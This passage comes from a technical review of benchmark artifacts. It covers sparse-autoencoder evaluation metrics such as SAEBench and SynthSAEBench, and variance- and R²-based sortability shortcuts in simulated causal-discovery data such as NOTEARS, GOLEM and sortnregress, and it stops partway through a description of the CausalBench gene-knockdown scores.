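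Chanin also tested both metrics on autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, so these results do not depend on the synthetic generator. When he deleted 500 directions, the scores for both perturbation and removal fell over the course of training, as if training made the autoencoders worse. When he deleted ten, the usual setting, the removal score fell for two of the four autoencoders. The perturbation score rose for all four, but it was very noisy. When he repeated the test on one unchanged autoencoder with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean. There is therefore evidence against spurious correlation removal from both synthetic and real data, while the main evidence against targeted probe perturbation at its usual setting is that its scores are so noisy.

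The favourable result for sparse probing depends more on how the synthetic data were generated. Every concept in the synthetic version is a true feature or a simple combination of a few, but a concept such as "doctor" may not correspond to a real model's features in this way. Sparse probing also does not use the learned directions. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a real autoencoder so that each activation strength was paired with the wrong direction, the score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. The score can therefore track alignment only if good strengths and good directions occur together. Two other SAEBench tests could not be checked against the synthetic features because they require text or a working language model.

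### How real activations depart from the sparse sum

The clearest known departure is a large constant offset. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some networks a few dimensions have large values for every input. If *μ* is the average activation and *w* is the vector that detects a feature, the response to an input *h* is

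w·h = w·μ + w·(h − μ)

When *μ* is large, the first term determines whether a detector responds. A detector that points away from *μ* never responds, so it receives no training signal and stays dead. Simon and colleagues added a large offset to artificial activations, and the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.38. It rose to 0.97 when they started the autoencoder's bias at the centre of the data, which removes the offset.

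Simon and colleagues then checked the explanation on real networks. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the offset relative to the variation around it predicted how many detectors would be dead at the start of training, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two ways of dying. In a protein model, removing the offset raised the number of known biological concepts that the autoencoder captured from 73 to 127. The synthetic finding held on real networks, probably because the researchers began with a property they had measured in real activations and tested the result there. The problem mainly affects protein and vision models. The researchers could train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried.

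Other departures are harder to establish. *PolySAE* (2026) questions whether features simply add up, and suggests that "Starbucks" might need a direction that no sum of "coffee" and "star" can supply, but this is an illustration rather than a measured result. Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. For the language model Gemma-2-9b, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that a linear formula could predict part of this error from the activation and that the rest was nonlinear. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error, with a larger nonlinear share, so some of the dark matter seems to consist of ordinary features that a general-purpose autoencoder had not learned. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposed model that adds a dense component to the sparse sum, but treats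 it as a possible but unconfirmed explanation.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of measurement. It reports errors between about 0.13 and 0.40 for autoencoders trained on text and image models, and treats these as small enough to support the sparse-sum assumption. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment undermines both inferences. Three designs left about a third of the variance unexplained even though the data were exact sparse sums, so a substantial error does not refute the assumption. A small error does not show that an autoencoder has found the right features either, because a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the data well.

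### The defence from noise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know that their generator leaves things out, including features that are not single directions and anything nobody has yet thought to model. They defend it on the grounds that scores on language models vary so much at random that small improvements can't be detected, and that training enough autoencoders to average out the noise often takes too much compute. Training one on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes, while some autoencoders in Chanin's later study took about 12 hours.

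That study supports the complaint. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants on Gemma-2-2b, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Low noise is an advantage, but a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. The two rankings of Matryoshka on SynthSAEBench disagree by far more than random noise would explain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend developing designs on synthetic data and then confirming them on language models. This can work when the designs differ greatly, because SAEBench's scores then tend to agree, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 in Chanin's study. The correlation was only 0.08 for the four similar variants, so the confirming step is least reliable for the small improvements that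 synthetic data are best at detecting.

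## Causal discovery: how simulated graphs give away the causal order

A simulator can also add an unintended pattern to the data. One example is a rise in variance along the causal order, in which every cause precedes its effects. Several new causal discovery methods scored very well on data with this pattern, but Reisach and colleagues then showed that simply sorting the variables by variance worked about as well.

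### What observation can reveal

Most simulated tests of causal discovery use a linear additive noise model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some random noise of its own:

X_j = Σ_k w_kj X_k + N_j

The weight w_kj is the strength of the arrow from X_k to X_j, or zero if there is no arrow. The noise terms N_j are independent of one another. Finding the causal graph means working out which weights are not zero.

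The chain A → B → C, its reverse, and the fork A ← B → C are hard to tell apart because in all three, the correlation between A and C disappears once B is held fixed. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent and form a Markov equivalence class. The graph A → B ← C belongs to a different class because A and C are independent but become dependent when B is held fixed. Two arrows that meet this way form a collider, which helps a method work out the directions of arrows.

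Some methods, such as PC and FGES, look only for the equivalence class. PC tests for independence, while FGES adds and removes arrows to improve a score. To find the whole graph, a method needs a further assumption. DirectLiNGAM assumes that the noise is non-Gaussian (not bell-shaped), and other methods assume that every noise term has the same variance. If the noise is Gaussian and its variances are unequal and unknown, methods are generally guaranteed to find only the equivalence class. A method that regularly finds the whole graph under those conditions must be using extra information.

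### The usual recipe

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, set out the usual way of simulating the data:

1. Draw a random graph without cycles. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every pair of variables has the same chance of being connected. In a scale-free graph, a few variables have many connections.
2. Choose a noise distribution and a standard deviation for each noise term.
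3. Draw a weight for each arrow independently, typically from between 0.5 and 2 with a random sign.
4. Draw the noise and compute the variables from causes to effects.

Each choice looks neutral, but together they make variance build up along the arrows. If X_j has only one cause, X_k, then

Var(X_j) = w² Var(X_k) + Var(N_j)

Any weight above 1 or below −1 therefore gives the effect a larger variance than its cause. Two thirds of the usual weights are in that range, and with smaller weights the added noise often still makes the effect's variance larger. The average squared weight is 1.75, so in a chain where every noise variance is 1, the expected variance is 1 for the first variable, 2.75 for the second, 5.81 for the third and about 358 for the tenth.

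When a variable has several causes, their influences can partly cancel, but this seldom happens if the weights are independent. Reisach and colleagues calculated that when a cause and its effect have no common ancestor and no second path between them, the effect has the larger variance with probability at least two thirds. The probability exceeds 93% if nothing else in the graph influences the cause.

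Real variables need not follow this pattern. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances can be measured in centimetres, yet the effect may vary less than the cause.

### Measuring the pattern

Varsortability is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance:

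v = Σ_k Σ_(i→j in Eᵏ) inc(i, j) / Σ_k Σ_(i→j in Eᵏ) 1

Here Eᵏ contains every pair of variables connected by a directed path of *k* arrows. The function inc(i, j) is 1 if X_j has the larger variance, ½ if the variances are equal, and 0 otherwise. A pair connected by paths of two different lengths counts twice.

Suppose A → B has a weight of 1.5, B → C has a weight of 0.5, and every noise variance is 1. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 3.25 and about 1.81. Variance rises from A to B and from A to C but falls from B to C, so *v* is 2/3. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by increasing variance gives a correct causal order, while 0.5 is no better than chance.

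Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear simulations that Reisach and colleagues ran, and denser graphs tended to have higher varsortability. In common nonlinear simulations, it averaged above 0.71 and varied more.

### How a change of units reverses an arrow

High varsortability matters only if a method uses it. Many methods do so through squared error, as an example with two variables shows. Suppose A causes B with a weight of 1.5 and both noise variances are 1. Then Var(A) = 1 and Var(B) = 1.5² + 1 = 3.25.

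The squared error of a graph is the total variance that remains after predicting each variable from its supposed causes. In A → B, A has no causes, so its whole variance of 1 remains. Predicting B from A leaves only B's noise, which has variance 1, so the total is 2. In B → A, the whole variance of B remains, which is 3.25, and predicting A from B leaves about 0.31, so the total is about 3.56. The correct graph, A → B, therefore has the lower squared error.

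Multiplying every value of A by 2, as a change of units might do, leaves the causal relationship the same but reverses the preference.

| Data | Var(A) | Var(B) | Error of A → B | Error of B → A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original units | 1 | 3.25 | 2 | 3.56 |
| A multiplied by 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 5 | 4.48 |
| Both standardised | 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The last row shows standardised data, in which each variable has been rescaled to have a variance of 1. Squared error then cannot separate the two graphs. In general, if *ρ* is the correlation between A and B,

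error(B → A) − error(A → B) = ρ² (Var(B) − Var(A))

With two variables, then, choosing the graph with the smaller squared error always means choosing the variable with the smaller variance as the cause.

### NOTEARS and GOLEM

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, introduced a method that minimises squared error over whole graphs. The number of possible graphs grows so fast that exact searches manage only a few dozen variables. NOTEARS avoids searching through them one by one by treating all the weights as continuous numbers. It minimises

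(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² subject to h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

where *X* is the table of *n* observations of *d* variables, *W* is the matrix of weights, and W ∘ W is the matrix of squared weights. The function *h* adds up the strengths of all the cycles in the graph, so it is zero only if there are none. With two variables whose weights are *a* for A → B and *b* for B → A, *h* is close to (ab)² when the weights are small, and it vanishes only if at least one arrow is missing. Because *h* is smooth, standard optimisation software can solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues needed only about 50 lines of Python and reported that NOTEARS outperformed existing methods.

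*On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* (2020) introduced a related method, GOLEM. It replaces squared error with a likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under a given model, and penalizes cycles instead of forbidding them. GOLEM-EV assumes equal noise variances and uses the logarithm of the total squared error, so it favors low-variance causes, as NOTEARS does. GOLEM-NV allows unequal noise variances and takes the logarithm of each variable's squared error before summing. In the two-variable example, it gives both directions the same score in any units, which is correct because the two graphs are Markov equivalent.

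Reisach and colleagues argue that variance also affects how these methods search. Both start from an empty graph and repeatedly adjust the weights in whatever direction most improves the score. In the example, the first adjustment that NOTEARS makes treats the two arrows alike, because it depends only on the covariance of A and B, which is 1.5. Suppose it gives both arrows the weight *c*. The push on each weight in the next adjustment is then proportional to

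A → B: 1.5 − c Var(A) = 1.5 − c

B → A: 1.5 − c Var(B) = 1.5 − 3.25c

If the first adjustment is the size that reduces the error most, *c* is about 0.71, so the next adjustment strengthens A → B and weakens B → A. One arrow must be removed to avoid a cycle, and the weaker one is more likely to be removed. If A is multiplied by 2, the same calculation favours B → A.

GOLEM-NV initially has the opposite tendency because it divides each push by the variance of the variable the arrow points to. Its first push is 1.5/3.25 ≈ 0.46 for A → B and 1.5 for B → A. On data with high varsortability, it should therefore favour arrows that point the wrong way at first.

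Reisach and colleagues conjecture that these early steps largely determine the final graph. They call their arguments preliminary and expect the details to depend on how each program carries out its search.

### Sorting instead of searching

To find out how far variance alone could get, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude method called sortnregress:

1. Sort the variables from the smallest variance to the largest.
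2. Use regression to predict each variable from all those before it in the order.
3. Apply a lasso penalty, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and choose its strength with a standard criterion that balances fit against the number of coefficients.
4. Draw an arrow for each coefficient that is not zero.

In the two-variable example, it draws A → B in the original units and B → A after A is doubled. If varsortability is 1, the sorted order is a correct causal order, and the regressions can recover the true graph with enough data.

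Reisach and colleagues compared sortnregress with the same procedure using a random order, on 10-variable graphs covering the full range of varsortability. Sortnregress was significantly better when varsortability was above 0.66, no different between 0.33 and 0.66, and significantly worse below 0.33. They had to discard many simulated models to fill the lower part of the range, even though they limited the weights to between 0.1 and 0.5 in absolute value.

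### The standardisation experiment

For the main comparison, Reisach and colleagues largely followed the set-ups of the NOTEARS and GOLEM papers. They simulated Erdős–Rényi graphs with two arrows per variable and scale-free graphs with two or four. The graphs had 10, 30 or 50 variables, and each dataset had 1,000 samples. They used Gaussian, exponential and Gumbel noise and repeated every combination of settings 10 times. They ran each method on both the raw data and a standardised copy.

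They scored the results with two metrics, and lower is better for both. The structural Hamming distance counts how many arrows must be added, removed or reversed to turn the estimated graph into the true one. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables for which the estimated graph would lead to a wrong prediction of how changing one affects the other.

| Method | What it relies on | Effect of standardising |
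|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV | Total squared error, with continuous search | Excellent results became far worse |
| MSE-GDS | Total squared error, adding one arrow at a time | Excellent results became far worse |
| GOLEM-NV | Separate error for each variable, starting from an empty graph | Results improved |
| PC, FGES, DirectLiNGAM | Criteria that ignore units | Results stayed much the same |
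| sortnregress | Order of the variances | Fell from the level of NOTEARS and GOLEM to that of a random order |

The gradient argument predicted the improvement in GOLEM-NV, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because MSE-GDS collapsed without using gradients. MSE-GDS adds whichever arrow reduces the squared error most, so a loss that depends on units is enough to cause the problem.

Reisach and colleagues tested two harmless explanations for the collapse, and neither accounted for it. The first was that the methods found the right equivalence class but chose the wrong member of it, which can happen with Gaussian noise of unequal variance. But on 10-variable graphs, the continuous methods also failed to recover the equivalence class from standardised data. The second was the rule for removing weak arrows. NOTEARS and GOLEM drop every weight smaller than 0.3, and standardising changes the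 size of the weights. However, the pattern held over a wide range of cut-offs, even when each result was scored with the cut-off that suited it best.

Variance also revealed much of the causal order in nonlinear simulations. Reisach and colleagues used an even cruder rule that draws an arrow from each variable to every variable with a larger variance. The table gives the average structural intervention distance over 10 repetitions. The number after each graph type is the number of arrows per variable.

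| Graph | Varsortability | Sorted by variance | Random order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 4 | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| Scale-free, 1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| Scale-free, 4 | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

These results show that variance carries a lot of information in nonlinear simulations too. Reisach and colleagues did not repeat the standardisation experiment on nonlinear methods, so the results don't establish whether any particular nonlinear method uses that information.

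### The dispute over the cause

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, challenged the explanation based on varsortability. Ng and Zhang had helped to develop GOLEM. They gave an example with three variables in which varsortability is 1 but squared error still picks the wrong graph. Relabelled in causal order, it is

A = N_A

B = ½A + N_B

C = A + ½B + N_C

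with noise variances of ½, 1 and ½. The variances of A, B and C are 0.5, 1.125 and about 1.53, so sorting gives the correct order. The true graph has a total squared error of 2, but reversing the arrow between B and C lowers it to about 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and an exhaustive search all returned the graph with the reversed arrow. Ng and colleagues also proved that such cases do not require finely tuned numbers, and that squared error can pick the true graph even when varsortability is low.

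They proposed a different explanation for the collapse. Let *r* be the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. An earlier theorem guarantees that squared error finds the true graph, given unlimited data, if

r < 1 + ξ/d

where *d* is the number of variables and *ξ* is the gap in score between the true graph and the next best. With equal noise variances, *r* is 1 and the condition holds. Standardising divides each noise variance by the total variance of its variable, which makes the noise variances very unequal. In simulated 50-variable graphs with a degree of 4, *r* rose from 1 to about 2,079. Ng and colleagues also varied *r* in data that they had not standardised, and the methods that assume equal noise variances got worse as it increased.

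The counterexample shows that high varsortability does not guarantee success. The experiment with *r* is less decisive, because very unequal noise variances will often also lower varsortability, since a cause with a lot of noise of its own can easily vary more than its effect. Neither experiment completely separates the two explanations.

On either explanation, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV did well because the scale of the simulated data contained information about the causal order. Equal noise variance also depends on the units in which the simulator records its variables. A researcher with real data in kilograms and dollars has no reason to expect it, and changing one of the units would destroy it.

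Ng and colleagues also counted GOLEM-NV's poor performance against the varsortability explanation, although it agrees with Reisach and colleagues' prediction that GOLEM-NV would start in the wrong direction. On 50-variable graphs with a varsortability of 0.97, its results had an average structural Hamming distance of 120 from the true equivalence class. An empty graph would have scored 50, and PC and FGES scored below 2. The original GOLEM study had started GOLEM-NV from the graph found by GOLEM-EV, so its good results there probably depended on squared error. When Ng and colleagues started it from the graph found by FGES instead, it did well on both raw and standardised data.

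### Other help from the same recipe

The cut-off of 0.3 may have given the continuous methods another advantage. The usual simulator never draws a weight smaller than 0.5, so the cut-off removes false arrows but rarely removes true ones. When Ng and colleagues shrank the weights to a half or a quarter of their usual size and used a million samples, a cut-off of 0.3 made every method they tested worse. They suggest that earlier comparisons with other methods may have been unfair, because the cut-off implicitly relied on knowledge of the true weights' size.

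Random graphs can also help methods that are not designed to find the direction of edges. Kugler and colleagues tested FLOP, which looks only for an equivalence class, by picking a random graph from the class it found. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 50 variables and non-Gaussian noise, the randomly chosen graphs were more accurate than DirectLiNGAM's, even though the data satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. These graphs usually have very small equivalence classes, so a random choice gets few arrows wrong. A chain of 50 variables without colliders has a class of 50 graphs. On such chains, FLOP still found the right connections, but their directions depended on the random choice, and it did worse than DirectLiNGAM.

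### Warnings and later use

A 2019 competition on climate time series had already suggested that the scale of the data could decide a benchmark. Ordinary regression on raw data beat purpose-built causal discovery algorithms. Reisach and colleagues attributed this to the size of the regression coefficients, which indicated where the causal links were. They recommended that benchmarks report varsortability and include sorting as a baseline.

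Researchers still use simulators with the same pattern. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) again found extremely high varsortability in raw data from both common types of random graph. It suggests that this is why DAGMA, a later continuous method, performed differently on raw and standardised data. *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026) found the same shortcut in simulated time series and removed it by standardising the data.

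Some developers now report the sorting baseline alongside their own results. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) compared a new method, GLIDE, with variance sorting on random graphs of 500 variables. GLIDE did better in three of four cases despite high varsortability, which is stronger evidence for it than a high score alone. Standardising the data makes variance sorting useless, but the 2023 paper by Reisach and colleagues identified a second pattern, R²-sortability, that remains after standardisation.

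## Attempts to remove the shortcut from simulated graphs

Some benchmark builders only standardise the variables. Ferdous and Gani measured the effect on their simulated time series with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds every arrow and adds no false ones. Sorting by variance scored 0.93 on the raw data. After standardisation it scored 0.81, and a random order scored 0.79. DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series, fell from 0.99 to 0.82. The random order did well partly because time already fixes the direction of any arrow between an earlier moment and a later one.

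The usual simulators also leave traces of the causal order that do not depend on the variables' scale, and standardising cannot remove these.

### Correlations that rise along a chain

Take the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, in which every weight and every noise variance is 1. Each step adds one unit of variance, so the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The covariance of two neighbours equals the variance of the earlier one, which gives

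correlation(X_j, X_{j+1}) = j / √(j(j + 1)) = √(j / (j + 1))

The three correlations are about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. They rise because each variable passes on more variance than the last, while the noise added at each step stays the same size. Standardising does not change correlations, so the strongest correlation still marks the end of the chain.

The correlations alone do not prove the direction, because the reversed chain is Markov equivalent and can reproduce them. But with unit noise, the reversed chain would need weights of about 1.73, 0.71 and 0.58, so anyone who knows that all the weights are 1 can rule it out. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) prove that for some kinds of graph, even weak prior knowledge about the weights is enough to direct some of the arrows in standardised data.

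### Sorting by predictability

Reisach and colleagues built a sorting rule on this pattern in 2023. If variance grows along the causal order and the noise does not, then a growing share of each variable's variance comes from its causes. Nobody can compute that share without knowing the causes, so they used R², the share that a regression on all the other variables can predict:

R² = 1 − Var(X_j − prediction of X_j) / Var(X_j)

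Doubling X_j multiplies both variances by four and leaves R² unchanged. If one of the other variables doubles, its regression coefficient halves and the prediction stays the same. R² is therefore the same in any units. R²-sortability uses the same formula as varsortability, with R² in place of variance, and has the same scale.

| In the four-variable chain | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
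| Variance before standardising | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share explained by causes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| R² | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

R² drops at X₄ because X₄ has no effect in the chain to help predict it. The chain's R²-sortability is therefore 0.75, although its varsortability before standardising is 1.

As a chain gets longer, the R² of its last variable approaches 1 if the average of log|*w*| over the weights *w* is positive. This average is about 0.16 when the weights' absolute values are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2, so variables late in a deep simulated graph become almost exact functions of their causes. Standardising then shrinks their noise to nearly nothing, and Reisach and colleagues point out that such data effectively no longer follow the additive noise model that the simulator was supposed to represent.

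To see how much R² reveals, they changed sortnregress to sort by R² and tested it on standardised data from 1,000 random graphs, each with 20 variables and 40 arrows. They scored the established methods PC and FGES generously, treating any arrow that either method left undirected as if it pointed the right way. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an R²-sortability close to 1, sorting by R² beat PC and did at least as well as FGES. On scale-free graphs, it beat both except at the lowest values of R²-sortability.

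Smaller weights lower the R²-sortability of Erdős–Rényi graphs, but they also make effects fade along long paths until a method can hardly detect them. In scale-free graphs with 50 variables, R²-sortability stayed close to 1 at every setting of weights and density that Reisach and colleagues tried.

### Standardising inside the simulator

Ormaniec and colleagues moved the standardisation into the simulator. Their internally standardised model goes through the variables in causal order and computes each one from its causes and fresh noise. It rescales each variable to mean 0 and variance 1 before using it to compute its effects, so variance cannot build up.

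In the chain with unit weights, every variable after the first now has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 before rescaling, so all three correlations are 1/√2, or about 0.71. The R² values are 0.50, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50. They are the same in both directions, so the R²-sortability is exactly 0.5. Ormaniec and colleagues also prove a more general result for linear models with equal noise variances. If the graph has no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored, knowing the range of the weights does not help to choose between Markov equivalent graphs.

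Two other repairs take a graph and draw its parameters with their own procedures, instead of drawing weights in the usual way. Herman, Wahl and colleagues proposed one in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025). An SCM, or structural causal model, is a graph together with the equations that produce each variable. Andrews and Kummerfeld (2026) adapted the onion method, a technique for generating random correlation matrices, to causal graphs.

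*A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* compared the three repairs with ordinary standardisation on random graphs of 30 variables. All of them kept varsortability around 0.5. But the internally standardised models had high R²-sortability, especially on scale-free graphs, although Ormaniec and colleagues had found little R²-sortability in commonly used graphs.

The number of causes probably explains the difference. In a chain, every variable after the first has one cause. With weights of 1, a single cause explains half of a variable's variance, while four independent causes explain four fifths of it. Variables late in a random graph tend to have more causes, so they remain easier to predict even if variance doesn't build up.

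### A trace in the graph itself

*A Topological Sorting Criterion* also describes a pattern that no choice of weights or noise can remove. It defines a variable's relatives as the variable itself, all its direct and indirect causes, and everything any of these affects. An effect has all the relatives of its causes and may have more, so the number of relatives never decreases from cause to effect.

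In the collider A → B ← C, A and C each have two relatives, because each is related only to itself and B, while B has three. A researcher can estimate these numbers without knowing the graph by counting how many variables each variable is significantly correlated with. Rel-sortability is the share of arrows that lead to a variable with more relatives, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the collider. In a chain, every variable is related to every other, so all the arrows are ties and rel-sortability is 0.5, its lowest possible value.

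Rel-sortability is high in Erdős–Rényi graphs with between one and about five arrows per variable, and many published simulations use graphs in this range. On graphs with one or two arrows per variable, a method that sorts variables by their estimated number of relatives and then runs the usual regressions was nearly as accurate as FLOP, the most accurate method in the comparison on all but the densest graphs. This held for ordinary, standardised and internally standardised data.

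FLOP's success was suspicious because it is designed to find only a Markov equivalence class. A theorem in the same paper partly explains the success. If rel-sortability is exactly 1, the equivalence class contains only the true graph, so finding the class means finding the graph. The theorem does not cover values just below 1, but the classes in these simulations tended to be small. The repaired generators cannot remove this advantage, because they change the weights on the arrows but not the arrows themselves.

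As a possible remedy, the paper suggests starting with a graph that may contain cycles, copying every variable for each moment in time, and letting arrows run only from one moment to the next. If every variable that influences another is also influenced by it, directly or indirectly, rel-sortability approaches 0.5 as the number of moments grows. So far only a proof and a numerical illustration support this proposal, and nobody has shown that such graphs resemble real systems more closely.

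### Tuning a generator to real scores

A researcher could also adjust a simulator until methods score on it as they do on real data, instead of removing patterns one at a time. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, tried this for the simplest causal problem, deciding which of two variables causes the other. Their real data were the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables, such as the altitude and temperature of cities, for which experts know which one is the cause.

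Their simulator chooses a distribution for the cause, a distribution for a hidden influence, and a type of function, such as linear or exponential, that produces the effect. They ran nine existing methods on every combination of these choices. They then looked for the mixture of combinations that minimises

‖Aw − b‖² + ‖w‖

where *A* holds each method's score on each combination, *b* holds the nine scores on the real pairs, and *w* gives the share of each combination in the mixture. The last term discourages mixtures that depend on only a few combinations.

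Because the data was tuned to match their scores on the real pairs, the nine methods scored about the same on both. Brogueira and Figueiredo admit that using this as proof of realism would be circular. They therefore repeated the tuning nine times, leaving out a different method each time and checking only that method's score. The average gap in accuracy between synthetic and real data doubled, from 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The closest of four older synthetic collections had a gap of 7.4 points, even though it includes some of the real pairs. The tuned mixture therefore reproduces real-data accuracy to some extent even for methods it was not fitted to.

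The tuned data are less reliable for choosing between methods. On a second measure, which accounts for a method's confidence in each answer, bQCD ranked third of nine methods on the real pairs but sixth on the tuned data, even though its own score was one of those used for the tuning.

Three distributions for the cause, three for the hidden influence and eight types of function make 72 combinations. Nine scores are too few to determine how those combinations are mixed, so very different mixtures might fit about equally well. A new method that relies on something none of the nine scored methods use could do well on one such mixture and badly on another.

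Brogueira and Figueiredo also trained a neural network, SynthNN, only on the tuned data. On average, it chose the right direction for 67.0% of the real pairs, which ranked it in the middle of the methods compared. But they say in a footnote that they picked the penalty term and its strength to optimise SynthNN's results, so those results are not an independent test of the data.

### Whether sortability is an artifact

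Kugler and colleagues ask why researchers work so hard to remove sortability when they could use it. Perfect varsortability makes the causal graph recoverable, as do non-Gaussian noise and equal noise variances, which researchers accept as ordinary assumptions. Assuming an equivalence class of size one would work equally well, but they say nobody had considered doing so before.

This argument is weakest for varsortability, because a change of units can create or destroy it. R² and the number of relatives do not depend on units, so a sortable pattern in either could be a real property of the system. The evidence so far is mixed on whether real systems have such patterns.

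Kugler and colleagues cite *Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2025) as evidence that sortability may be a property of some real data. If so, it is not always a product of simulation. This evidence gives less support to sorting as a practical method, because in a time series the order of events already gives the direction of many arrows.

The widely used protein dataset has an R²-sortability of 0.82, which seems to support the same view, but when Reisach and colleagues sorted its 11 proteins by R², the resulting graphs gave wrong predictions for an average of 48 pairs of proteins, compared with 44 for PC and 53 for a graph with no arrows. The dataset's accepted graph has a rel-sortability of only 0.50. Across the other networks that *A Topological Sorting Criterion* examined, rel-sortability ranged from 0.50 to 0.96, with the highest values in a graph of 223 variables and a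 graph of a complete factory production line.

All these figures depend on the accepted graph being right. A researcher who does not know the graph cannot compute the sortability of her data, so she would have to justify the assumption from her knowledge of the field. Kugler and colleagues could fairly reply that accepted assumptions also can't be fully tested. Many methods, for example, assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain only the independences the graph implies.

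Their second argument is that removing one special property creates another. In an internally standardised model, rescaling a variable also shrinks the weights of the arrows pointing to it. A variable with eight independent causes, each with a weight of 1, has a variance of 9 before rescaling, so each weight becomes 1/3. Weak links are hard to tell from missing ones, which brings the data closer to a violation of faithfulness and puts methods that depend on detecting every link at a disadvantage. In Kugler and colleagues' experiment, however, FLOP did only slightly worse on internally standardised data than on ordinary data, so the new bias seems much smaller than the one that made NOTEARS look excellent.

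The comparison of FLOP with DirectLiNGAM shows that the choice of simulator can easily decide a result. FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM on random graphs, where the equivalence classes are small, but lost on chains. Anyone who took the random graphs as typical would have credited FLOP for a result that was due to the graphs. Other test conditions also affected the results.

| Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|
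| Denser random graphs | FLOP deteriorates quickly, while DirectLiNGAM stays fairly stable |
| Noise close to Gaussian | DirectLiNGAM fails, while FLOP is unaffected |
| Eight causes per variable, counting wrong arrows | FLOP wins |
| The same graphs, counting wrong conclusions about causal effects | DirectLiNGAM wins |

On the densest graphs, a longer search did not help FLOP. It found incorrect graphs that scored at least as well as the true one by its own criterion.

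Kugler and colleagues conjecture that artifacts can only be relocated, never eliminated, because any simulator has to favour some possible models over others. These repairs fit the conjecture, since standardising left R²-sortability, and the generators built to control R²-sortability left rel-sortability. Even if they are right, some simulators are better than others. A pattern that depends on the choice of units is worse in a benchmark than one that some real systems share, and a small bias does less damage than one that lets a sorting rule match the best methods.

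Kugler and colleagues recommend changing one condition at a time until each method fails, and reporting where that happens. This tells practitioners which conditions a method needs, but they still have to find out whether their own data meet them.

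## Causal discovery methods on measured data

Researchers need measurements from a system whose causes are known to show that a method with inflated scores on simulated graphs also fails on real data, but few such datasets exist.

### The protein-signalling data

Researchers who test causal discovery methods on measured data usually use the Sachs dataset, which covers 11 proteins and was published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005. Reisach and colleagues ran each method on the dataset's 853 observations made without intervention and compared the output with an accepted graph of 17 arrows. The varsortability was 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5, so methods that exploit variance should have lost their advantage.

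Across ten resampled versions of the data, no method was consistently best, and most did about as well as regressions in a random order or an empty graph, which has no arrows. The empty graph beat most of the methods on structural Hamming distance. Standardising the data made a small difference, in no consistent direction.

These results, including the figure of 0.57, depend on a disputed reference graph. By a rough calculation, if the true graph also has 17 arrows, at least nine of the 17 accepted arrows would have to be wrong for a perfect method to score no better than the empty graph. An incomplete reference could have the same effect, because any true arrow missing from it would count as an error when the method found it. The Sachs result therefore shows that the methods did not repeat their excellent simulated scores, but it can't settle how much of the shortfall is due to the methods.

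### Scoring a gene network without knowing it

Experiments can be used to test causal discovery methods when the true graph is unknown. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used two large datasets in which biologists had reduced the activity of one chosen gene in each cell and then measured the activity of many others. One dataset covers 622 of these knock-downs in the leukaemia cell line K562, and the other covers 383 in the retinal cell line RPE1. Each contains about 163,000 cells, including more than 10,000 control cells with no knock-down. *CausalBench* kept back 20% of the cells for scoring.

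If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, knocking down A should change B. The first score measures the size of that change:

mean effect = average over predicted arrows A → B of W(B when A is knocked down, B in control cells)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If knocking down A lowers B by 0.5 in every cell, W is 0.5.

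The second score, the false omission rate, checks what the method left out. It takes random pairs of genes with no directed path from A to B in the predicted graph, and tests whether knocking down A nevertheless changed B:

false omission rate = false negatives / (false negatives + true negatives)

The test uses a 5% significance threshold, so even a perfect graph would score about 0.05.

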